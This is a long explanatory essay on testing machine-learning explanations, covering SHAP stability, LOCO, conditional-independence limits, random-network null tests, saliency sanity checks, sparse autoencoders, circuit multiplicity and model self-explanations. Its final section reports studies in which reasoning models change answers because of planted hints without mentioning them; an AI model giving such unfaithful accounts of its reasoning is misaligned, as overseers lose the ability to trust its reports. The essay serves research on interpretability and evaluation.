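Someone who keeps adding samples until one feature comes out ahead will too often find a difference between features that are tied. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore offer two ways to continue sampling safely: a stricter test that remains valid whenever the user stops, and a procedure that discards the inconclusive samples and draws new ones.

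They checked their tests on 30 inputs from each of five datasets, running SHAP 50 times on each input. The rate of wrong rankings never exceeded α. But for data on German loan applicants, at α = 0.05, they could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. Their proofs assume that scores are independent and normally distributed with known variances, and these assumptions hold only approximately. A verified ranking is only the ranking that exact Shapley values would give for the chosen comparison cases.

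### Guarantees about the data

Dr Jill's search for a marker of the disease needs a different kind of test, because she wants to know about patients. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) introduced leave-one-covariate-out inference, or LOCO, which trains the model again without feature j and measures how much worse it predicts new cases. For a new case with features X and outcome Y, the increase in error is

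$$\Delta_j=\bigl|Y-\hat\mu_{-j}(X)\bigr|-\bigl|Y-\hat\mu(X)\bigr|$$

where μ̂ is the full model and μ̂₋ⱼ is the model trained without the feature. Suppose that removing a blood marker increases the error for 60 of 100 new patients. If an increase were no more likely than a decrease, a result at least this strong would occur less than 3% of the time. This calculation concerns the median increase, and *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) shows that inference about the median needs weaker assumptions than inference about the mean.

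LOCO requires training one extra model for every feature, and it measures only what a feature adds to all the others. If two blood markers are exact copies, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) makes the more general criticism that LOCO misses value that features share. LOCO also doesn't explain the software that diagnosed Jack, since the retrained models may work differently.

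*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves that if the models predict as well as possible, a nonzero LOCO score means the feature carries information about the outcome that the other features lack. In other words, Watson's conditional hypothesis is false for that feature. But real models may not predict as well as possible, and any test of this hypothesis is limited in what it can do without assumptions.

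Shah and Peters (2018) prove this limit in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. Let X be heart rate, Y the disease and Z the rest of the record, and suppose Z consists of continuous measurements. The null hypothesis is that X carries no information about Y once Z is known. If a test has a type I error rate of at most α for every distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, its power is at most α against every alternative, however many patients Dr Jill has. At α = 0.05, a test that ignored the data and rejected the null hypothesis at random 5% of the time would have at least as much power.

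Roughly, this is because the distant decimal places of Z could encode X. Knowing Z exactly would then determine X, so X could add no information about Y, but no one could detect the encoding from a finite sample. A test that allows for every such possibility can never safely reject the hypothesis. This problem doesn't arise when testing whether X and Y are related without taking Z into account, because shuffling X among the patients shows what chance alone would produce.

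Shah and Peters also identify cases where a valid and useful test exists. If Z takes only a few values, Dr Jill can test within each group of patients. She can also test if she knows how X varies given Z. An auditor of the software always knows this, because the auditor chooses the inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't limit what people can learn about the software by running it, although it does limit what they can learn about Jack's disease from data.

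Knockoffs rely on such knowledge. For each feature, the method generates a fake version that is related to the other features in the same way as the real one but adds no information about the outcome. A feature that adds nothing is as likely to score below its fake as above it. If 40 features score above their fakes by some margin and 3 score below by that margin, the method estimates that at most (1 + 3)/40, or 10%, of the 40 are false discoveries. Watson cites a version by Gimenez and Zou for local explanations. The method requires a model of how all the features vary together, and a bad model invalidates the guarantee.

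Shah and Peters propose a test that predicts X from Z and Y from Z by any regression method, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. Its validity rests on a different assumption, that both regressions are accurate enough, which researchers know how to judge. The test can miss some relationships, such as Y = X² when X is symmetric about zero. *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) sets out to compare how efficiently this test and LOCO use data.

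### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had deliberately made very many comparisons without correcting for how many would come out positive by chance.

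*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a version of BERT whose learned weights were all replaced with random ones. The randomized model processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some summaries of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

The correlations are the easier problem, because about 50 of 1,000 comparisons would reach that threshold by chance, and a standard correction removes them. The probe can succeed because even a random network responds differently to different words, which lets the probe learn which activations go with words of praise. Its accuracy is real, but it does not show that the network had learned to recognise sentiment.

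The paper distinguishes four ways for an explanation to go wrong:

- Estimation error: the result would change with another sample, random seed or setting. Unstable SHAP rankings are an example.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a straight line has to describe x³ − x over a wide window.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
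- A mismatch between measurement and claim: a researcher measures one thing and draws a conclusion about another, as with the probe on the random BERT.

Its proposal is to treat explanations as estimates. Researchers first specify a distribution μ of questions about the model, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\bigl[D\bigl(q(f),S_e(q)\bigr)\bigr]$$

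where q(f) is the model's true answer to question q and S_e(q) is the answer that e implies. For LIME, the questions are the outputs for variants near x, the permitted explanations are short linear models, and D is the squared difference. The researcher has only a finite number of answers, so the result is an estimate and needs a margin of error like any other. If even the best permitted explanation has a large error, the explanations are of the wrong kind. If several share the smallest error, the questions can't decide between them.

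### When several explanations fit

The paper illustrates non-identifiability with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To find the circuit that carries the signal, a researcher sets the units outside a candidate circuit to 0.

| | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | Output for X = 0 with A set to 1 | Output for X = 0 with B set to 1 |
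|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits match the network perfectly on ordinary inputs, so more tests of this kind would not distinguish them. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B. These two predict different outputs only when the researcher sets one unit to 1 while the input is 0. Until the researcher runs that test, the correct report is that either unit is enough. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

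Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give an example that matters for an audit. A system translates "the doctor" into Spanish as masculine, and one neuron determines that choice. Suppose that in the examples studied, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might represent the profession, which would suggest bias, or a gender stated in the text, which would not. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish these explanations, but a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor would. A severe test therefore has to include cases where the rival explanations make different predictions.

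### Is beating a random network enough?

*The Dead Salmons* also describes a test for explanations that would look just as good on a network that had learned nothing. Choose a score for how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy. Apply the same method to B null models, for example networks of the same design with random weights, and count how many score at least as high as the real network. Then

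$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of null models that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

If 7 of 99 random networks do as well as the real one, p = (7 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The added 1s count the real network as one of the group. If it were no different from the others, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. The test is valid for any number of random networks, but with 20 the smallest possible p is already 0.048. In the film-review case, probes on a properly trained BERT did not pass this test at any layer.

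The paper itself calls beating a random network "a low bar". Researchers can make the test harder by choosing a null model that lacks only the thing they claim to have found. For example, they can keep the learned word representations and randomise the later layers to test whether those layers add anything.

Random networks can also be the wrong comparison. The paper suggests scoring feature attributions by how well they match the actual effects of changing the inputs. But a random network is still a function of its inputs, so a perfect attribution method would get a perfect score on it too. All the null models would then tie with the real network, and p would be 1 even though the explanation was exactly right. The test suits claims about what a network has learned, but not a claim such as "lowering the heart rate would change this output", which Dr Jill can check directly.

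### Do explanations need error rates at all?

Watson argues that severity doesn't depend on the dispute over whether tests should accept or reject hypotheses. Bayesians may object to the whole framework, since they express uncertainty as degrees of belief and many dislike such tests. But suppose a Bayesian starts out thinking it equally likely that Jack's age never matters and that it matters at 5% of nearby points. After 20 queries without a change, the probability that it never matters rises to 74%, and after 59 it reaches 95%. Bayesians therefore also learn more from the longer test.

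The approaches still differ on some points. A Bayesian who started at 10% would reach only 70% after the same 59 queries, and many Bayesians would see no need to correct for when the sampling stopped. Slack and colleagues combined the approaches by producing Bayesian intervals and then counting how often those intervals were right.

A second objection is that a fixed model always gives the same output for the same input, so there is no sampling error to estimate. This is correct when an auditor can check every relevant input, as with the four combinations of conditions in the loan example. But a model with 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion possible inputs, and an auditor who tests a random sample could get a different result from another sample. Exact calculation also removes only estimation error. People could still draw the wrong conclusion from the slopes of x³ − x, even though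 those slopes are exact.

The most practical difficulty is that an error rate usually describes a method over many cases, while Jack has only one explanation. Intervals that are right 95% of the time on average could be wrong much more often for unusual patients like Jack. Goldwasser and Hooker partly address this by reporting the worst error rate among their 30 inputs instead of the average, but none of those inputs was Jack's.

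Dr Jill can test Jack's explanation by using it to predict the software's diagnosis for altered versions of his record. She should choose versions that LIME didn't use to fit its weights, because the explanation would match the ones it did use fairly well even if it failed elsewhere. She should also include some for which a rival explanation predicts a different diagnosis.

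## How well do attributions and counterfactuals do when the right answer is known?

Dr Jill can test a single explanation by altering Jack's record and running the software again. To judge a whole method, researchers apply it to models for which they already know part of the right answer. They have three main ways to arrange this:

- They can destroy what a network has learned by replacing its weights with random numbers. An explanation that stays the same probably didn't depend on what the network had learned, but one that changes may still be wrong.
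- They can build the data so that only certain features carry information about the answer, then check whether explanations pick out those features. This gives a score for every input, but the trained model may not use the features its designers intended.
- They can plant a shortcut, such as a hospital tag on every X-ray of one class, and check whether explanations reveal it. Adding the tag to other X-rays confirms that the model relies on it, but the right importance of everything else in the image remains unknown.

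### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) were concerned that people judged saliency maps by eye. An edge detector marks the outlines in a picture without using any network, yet its output looks much like some saliency maps. The researchers therefore randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which could be learned only by memorising them.

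Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, a coarser method based on the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge because the outline of a bird remained visible after several groups of layers had been randomised, even though the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost at once. Someone who looked only at the absolute values could have missed that change.

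Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute what a failure means. They point out that a handwritten digit is often the only object in its picture, so a random network may respond to it just as a trained one does. The maps for the two networks could then look alike and both be right. When Yona and Greenfeld trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, Guided Backpropagation produced clearly different maps for the trained and random networks.

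Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test scores similarity. A common measure, SSIM, compares two maps A and B patch by patch and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If a method outputs pure noise, the covariance is about zero and the similarity is very low. The test would count this as a near-perfect result.

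Binder and colleagues also argue that a good explanation should stay partly the same when the network's upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them can't make the network respond to it, so the explanation should still mark the lake as unimportant. They conclude that the randomisation test should not be used to rank methods. When they tested methods by covering up parts of images instead, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients.

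Neither reply disputes that an explanation of a model has to depend on the model. But passing the test is only weak evidence that a method is correct. For the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂). A faulty method that returned (w₂, w₁) would change just as much when someone randomised the weights. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient, and Yona and Greenfeld's experiment shows that even a failure needs confirming on more than one task.

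Researchers still use the test in this more modest role. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a 2024 version that makes the results more stable by averaging them over noisy copies of the input. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs the test on its own method as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and acknowledges Binder and colleagues' objections.

### Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

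An auditor who already suspects a problem can often measure it directly. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, argue that explanations are needed for the problems nobody anticipates, since measures of bias cover only known attributes. They cite a hiring system that rejected applicants for a clerk's job who did not mention floor-buffing, a requirement few auditors would have thought to test for.

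Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this use in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted one of three shortcuts in a single class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

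The table shows how closely each method's maps resembled a map that highlights only the tag. All the images contained the tag, but only some of the models relied on it. The scores are SSIM values, which are close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical images.

| Method | Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
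| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, most clearly with Guided Backpropagation. But they also highlighted it when the model ignored it, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that the model relies on it. For the dog photographs, plain gradients resembled the tag-only map slightly more for the normal model than for the model that relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

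Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of normal and tag-reliant models on images without the tag, to imitate an engineer who doesn't know about the tag. They concluded that the maps would not alert the engineer, but their results are less clear. For the hand X-rays, every method except Guided Backpropagation gave a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their scale, so the maps did differ. However, the maps of two normal models might differ as much, and an engineer usually has only one model to look at.

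Even a perfect explanation might not help here, because if an X-ray has no tag, the correct explanation of its diagnosis may not involve tags at all. Part of the engineer's difficulty is finding the right images to explain. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some methods may be able to detect it.

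Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some were told about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad, the study included a ranking of influential training images and TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept chosen by the user.

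| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Shortcut model, not warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Judging by median ratings, no group clearly rejected the shortcut model without a warning, and only the TCAV group did with one. Still, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the shortcut model's median rating from 4 to 3 without a warning and left the normal model's at 4. This effect is too small to rely on in a hospital, but it suggests the explanations carried some information even for people who suspected nothing.

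### Images with known informative features

A planted shortcut tests one feature at a time. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built images in which they knew which pixels carried information about the class. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains a T or an L made of four blocks, or both, on a noisy background. There are four problems:

1. Linear: a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right is added to the background.
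2. Multiplicative: the same shapes weaken the background instead of being added to it.
3. Moving: a T or an L appears anywhere in the image, in any of four rotations.
4. Two shapes: both appear, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

Each problem comes with three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. In smoothed noise, neighbouring pixels are correlated, so a pixel just outside the shape can act as a suppressor, helping the model cancel the noise inside it. With 40,000 images for each combination, Clark and colleagues trained up to three types of model and tested 16 attribution methods. One of their scores is the share of all importance that falls on the set F of informative pixels:

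$$\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

where s_i is the importance of pixel i. In the two-shape problem, the shapes cover at least an eighth of the image, so a map that spread importance evenly would score at least 0.125.

No method was best overall. Most did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise, as Clark and colleagues had predicted. On smoothed noise, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the methods in the moving and two-shape problems, although it doesn't use the model. The moving shapes also contrasted strongly with their background, which made them easy for an edge detector to find.

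The main weakness of this kind of benchmark is that its right answer comes from the data, while the explanation is of a model. A model might use only part of the T, and Clark and colleagues allow for this because the score above doesn't penalise a map for leaving out informative pixels. But a model might also use the background to cancel noise, and a map that correctly shows this loses points. A low score therefore shows that a method is a poor guide to which pixels carry information about the class, but not necessarily that it misdescribes the model.

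The two-shape problem is like the earlier example Y = X₁ · X₂, in that no single pixel is associated with the class. The benchmark therefore also counts pixels as informative if they determine the class by construction.

### Reducing false attributions

PatternLocal, a method that Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, designed for this problem, starts from the weights w of a local linear surrogate such as LIME's. It then takes real training cases near the input, calculates the surrogate's output ỹ = wᵀx for each, and measures how each feature varies with that output:

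$$a_j=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,\tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y)+\lambda}$$

Here λ keeps the estimate stable when there are few cases. In the earlier suppressor example, X₁ = Y − X₂ and the model is X₁ + X₂, so the weights are (1, 1). The output equals Y, which is unrelated to X₂. With λ = 0 and all cases included, PatternLocal gives (1, 0), so the suppressor X₂ gets a score of zero.

Gjølbye and colleagues give a similar proof for a nonlinear example, but it uses covariances from the whole population, which may differ from those among cases close to the input. Continuous features vary almost independently within a very small neighbourhood, so PatternLocal's result is again proportional to the original weights. PatternLocal therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to show how the features are related.

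On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods in the moving-shape and two-shape problems, though edge detectors matched or beat it for moving shapes on smoothed noise. The results were more mixed on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the model had to tell round lesions from irregular ones. In the table, distance is how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the greatest distance between any two pixels. Lower is better in every column.

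| Method | Distance, all regions | Importance outside lesions, all regions | Distance, top regions | Importance outside lesions, top regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Edge detector (Laplace) | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than Integrated Gradients when Gjølbye and colleagues included all regions. When they kept only regions with an importance above 0.9 out of 1, PatternLocal's distance was about half of LIME's and the lowest of the nine methods. Integrated Gradients still placed less of its importance outside the lesions than PatternLocal did on average, although its results varied widely between scans.

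The comparison may also favour PatternLocal. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings by comparing its maps with the known answers on a separate set of images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one and plain gradients had none. A hospital with real scans would have no known answers to tune against. PatternLocal also needs similar training cases and images that line up with one another, such as brain scans rather than everyday photographs.

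Another approach is to remove the correlations before training. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) applied five transformations that remove or reduce correlations between pixels, then trained new models on the transformed images. They used 8-by-8 versions of the XAI-TRIS images and 16 attribution methods. Three of the transformations brought the scores for smoothed noise, averaged over methods and problems, nearly back to the level for independent noise. The other two helped less, and the gains varied considerably between attribution methods.

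In a simple case with two features, Clark and colleagues found that only one of the five transformations, partial regression, led the best model to give the suppressor zero weight. It was one of the two less effective transformations on the images. Partial regression replaces each feature with the part that the others can't predict. In the example above, it replaces X₁ with X₁ + X₂, which already equals Y. The new model can ignore the second feature only because the preprocessing has already added X₂ to X₁. A zero weight would therefore mislead someone who wants to know whether the whole system uses X₂. Like LOCO, whitening requires training a new model, so it can't explain one that is already in use.

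### Counterfactuals and training examples

A counterfactual's claim about the model's output is easy to check by running the model on the changed input. Known-answer tests are more useful for checking what people then infer about the world. In the suppressor example, the model's output for the input (0, 1) is 1. Two inputs in the data, (−2, 1) and (0, −1), are equally close to it and have an output of −1. The second changes only X₂, which has no relation to the target, Y. It explains the model correctly, but changing X₂ in the world would not change Y. Haufe and colleagues conclude from proofs of this kind that recommendations based on counterfactuals are relevant only for changing the model's output.

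Adebayo and colleagues used the planted shortcuts to test explanation by training examples. They used influence functions to rank training images by how much they affected a prediction. When the X-ray contained the shortcut and the model relied on it, more of the top-ranked images contained it too. This held for all three shortcuts, including the blur that the saliency maps had missed.

An engineer would still have to choose an X-ray with the shortcut and notice what the top-ranked images have in common. A standard check for such rankings is whether the top images belong to the same class as the image being explained. Because the shortcut appeared in only one class, a faulty model that relies on it could do better on this check and look more trustworthy.

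### When attributions found the right features

Attributions did best when the relevant part of the image was visible and clearly separate from the rest. Yona and Greenfeld placed photographs of objects from two groups side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. In their examples, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso but not the baboon, while an untrained network's maps highlighted both.

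The accuracy of attributions also depended on the background and the type of model. In XAI-TRIS, attributions were usually more accurate when the background pixels were independent of one another. For moving shapes, they were most accurate for convolutional networks, which detect the same pattern everywhere in an image. On smoothed noise, a convolutional network classified all the moving shapes correctly and an ordinary network classified 99.5% of them correctly. Their explanations still differed greatly in quality, so a model's accuracy does not indicate how well attributions will work on it.

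Adebayo and colleagues recommend using attributions for planted shortcuts only to confirm a suspected shortcut that is visible in the image. The user should choose images that contain the shortcut and explain the model's output for the class linked to it. Because the attribution maps also highlighted tags that models ignored, the user should then add the suspected tag to images of other classes and check whether the predictions change.

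## How do explanations of language models fare under demanding tests?

Researchers often examine a language model's internals or ask the model for its reasons, instead of scoring the words in its input. Either approach could avoid some of the problems with attributions, because researchers can study the internals on ordinary text, without deleting words, and a model can give its reasons in terms the reader already understands. But a convincing explanation of either kind can still be wrong, so both need tests they could fail.

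### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations h as a sum of a few patterns from its dictionary:

$$h\approx b+\sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here d_j is the direction of pattern j, z_j is how strongly the pattern is active (usually zero), and b is a constant. Dictionaries often contain tens of thousands of patterns, too many for people to label, so a language model usually writes the labels. To check a label, researchers give a language model the label and passages with some words marked, and ask it which markings fit the label. They often take high scores as a sign that the autoencoder has found something meaningful.

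Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the label scores of the trained and random networks overlapped. The scores differed more for the smallest models. The procedure can still give low scores, since they fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each word a new random representation every time it occurred.

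The labels for the random networks may well be correct, because even a random network responds consistently to a given word. As with the probe on the random BERT, correct labels don't show that the network had learned anything. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the label scores did not capture. In the trained networks, patterns in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in the random networks they stayed tied to one word or a few.

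Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. One version fixed the directions of the patterns at random and learned only when each should be active. On activations from Gemma 2, the partly random autoencoders did nearly as well as fully trained ones on four standard tests.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
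|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from single patterns | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the patterns the network uses. But the results don't show that training achieves nothing, because training could still change one of the partly random versions considerably. In that version, training could move each direction as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. That allows a component of 0.6 in a learned direction, which is large given that two unrelated directions in this network typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

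Korznikov and colleagues got a more worrying result from artificial activations, which they built from 3,200 known directions with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were far more common than others, as researchers believe is true of real networks. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of the right size. All four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common, so an auditor could easily miss a rare but dangerous pattern.

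Another check is whether retraining the autoencoder produces the same patterns. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, varying only the random starting point. On average, a pattern from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others. Most patterns recurred in either nearly every run or almost none.

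Removing the stable patterns also harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The labels of stable patterns described phrases more often, and fragments of words less often, than those of unstable patterns. Someone who wants to rely on a particular pattern can therefore benefit from training a few more autoencoders to see whether it recurs. But a pattern that recurs on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Lee and colleagues cite a pattern for refusing requests, found in chat transcripts, that did not generalise to ordinary web text.

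### Attributing outputs to internal patterns

Researchers can use SHAP to score the patterns in a dictionary, as they do with input features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a probe on the activity of 32,768 patterns in GPT-2 to predict whether a film review was positive, and calculated each pattern's average SHAP value. To test these scores, they strengthened 116 of the patterns, one at a time, and measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

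The size of a pattern's SHAP value had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of its effect when the probe was linear, and 0.28 when the probe was a small neural network. For direction, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The average SHAP values weakly indicated how much a pattern mattered, but did not indicate whether it made GPT-2's output more positive or negative.

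The result for direction says less about SHAP than it seems to, because of how the values were averaged. For a linear probe with weight w_j on pattern j, the average SHAP value is

$$\Phi_j=w_j\,(\bar x_j-\mu_j)$$

where x̄_j is the pattern's average activity in the 2,000 reviews being explained and μ_j is its average in 100 comparison reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference between them is mostly noise and is about as likely to be negative as positive. The sign of Φ_j is then close to a coin toss, whatever GPT-2 does. The probe's weights alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

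Another problem is that SHAP explained the probe, while the experiment changed GPT-2. The earlier experiments on probes showed that a probe can rely on information the network doesn't use, so SHAP could describe the probe correctly and still fail this test.

SHAP values for single reviews did carry some information about direction. Among active patterns, their average correlation with the signed effects was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the network. Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which patterns had changed. SHAP ranked a changed pattern above an unchanged one 79% of the time when they added a clause expressing an opinion, but only 52% of the time, close to chance, when they deleted the only opinion word.

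SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another much more closely than any of them agreed with the measured effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that their attributions are correct. The study covers one model, one autoencoder and one task.

### One behaviour, thousands of circuits

Finding circuits involves many choices, such as how to switch off a connection and how to measure the effect, even though researchers intervene on the network itself. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts who made different reasonable choices would reach the same conclusion. This matters legally because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic.

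Mahale used GPT-2 and a well-studied task, completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale fixed the plan in advance and varied seven choices, taking every option from published work. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 52% of those, the rule for setting the circuit's size produced no circuit. The other 7,561 each produced one, which a fixed program turned into a claim about which layers were most involved and how many components took part.

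The main measure is the probability that two analyses chosen at random give different claims:

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where n_c is the number of analyses that give claim c and N is the total. Mahale's plan set 20% as the threshold for calling the claims unstable, and the result was 73.2%. The most common claim, with 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends on many components, mostly in early layers. The next, with 28.5%, was that it depends on a few components, mostly in late layers.

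Some of this variation is legitimate, because one metric measures whether the circuit can do the task alone and another measures whether the network fails without it. Attribution methods differ in a similar way. But when Mahale compared only analyses that used the same metric, 59.4% of pairs still differed. When the claim mentioned only the layers and both circuits were the same size, 27.1% differed.

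The circuits had little in common, which suggests they were not just different descriptions of one mechanism. Half of all pairs shared at most 4% of their connections. Two circuits also agreed about 60% of the time on which examples they got right, almost exactly what chance would produce given their accuracy (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Mahale also compared the circuits with random ones of the same sizes. The table shows how often two claims differed.

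| Comparison | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Pairs of equal size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Pairs of equal size, under 5,000 connections | 45% | 70% |

Among circuits of equal size, those found by the search are more consistent than random ones, which is good evidence that the search finds something real. The random circuits look more consistent in the first row only because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component and so always leads to the same claim.

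The last row is calculated from Mahale's figures for each circuit size. At 5,000 connections and above, the discovered circuits also all lead to the same claim, and these pairs lower the average in the second row. For smaller circuits, the ones people could hope to understand, two analyses of equal size lead to different claims about 45% of the time.

The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale plans to replicate it on a Pythia model. Its claims are also cruder than the usual circuit description, which explains what each component does. But an analyst who can't reliably tell whether a behaviour depends on early or late layers has little basis for a more detailed account.

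### Asking the model for its reasons

A common test of self-explanations plants a hint in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If removing the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should have mentioned the hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of this kind, including *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Yanda Chen and others, 2025). The 2026 paper argues that the test is becoming less useful because newer models fall for such hints less often. The test can also reveal only one kind of omission.

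Their own test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers, much as Dr Jill could use Jack's explanation to predict the diagnosis for altered records:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and the record of a similar patient, and predicts the first model's answer for that patient.
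3. The predictor tries again with the explanation.
4. The researchers run the first model on the similar patient and compare its answer with both predictions.

They measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation provides:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is one third, because the error rate falls from 30% to 20%. The similar cases came from real datasets and differed from the original in at most two features, which avoided the impossible inputs that Hooker and Mentch warned about.

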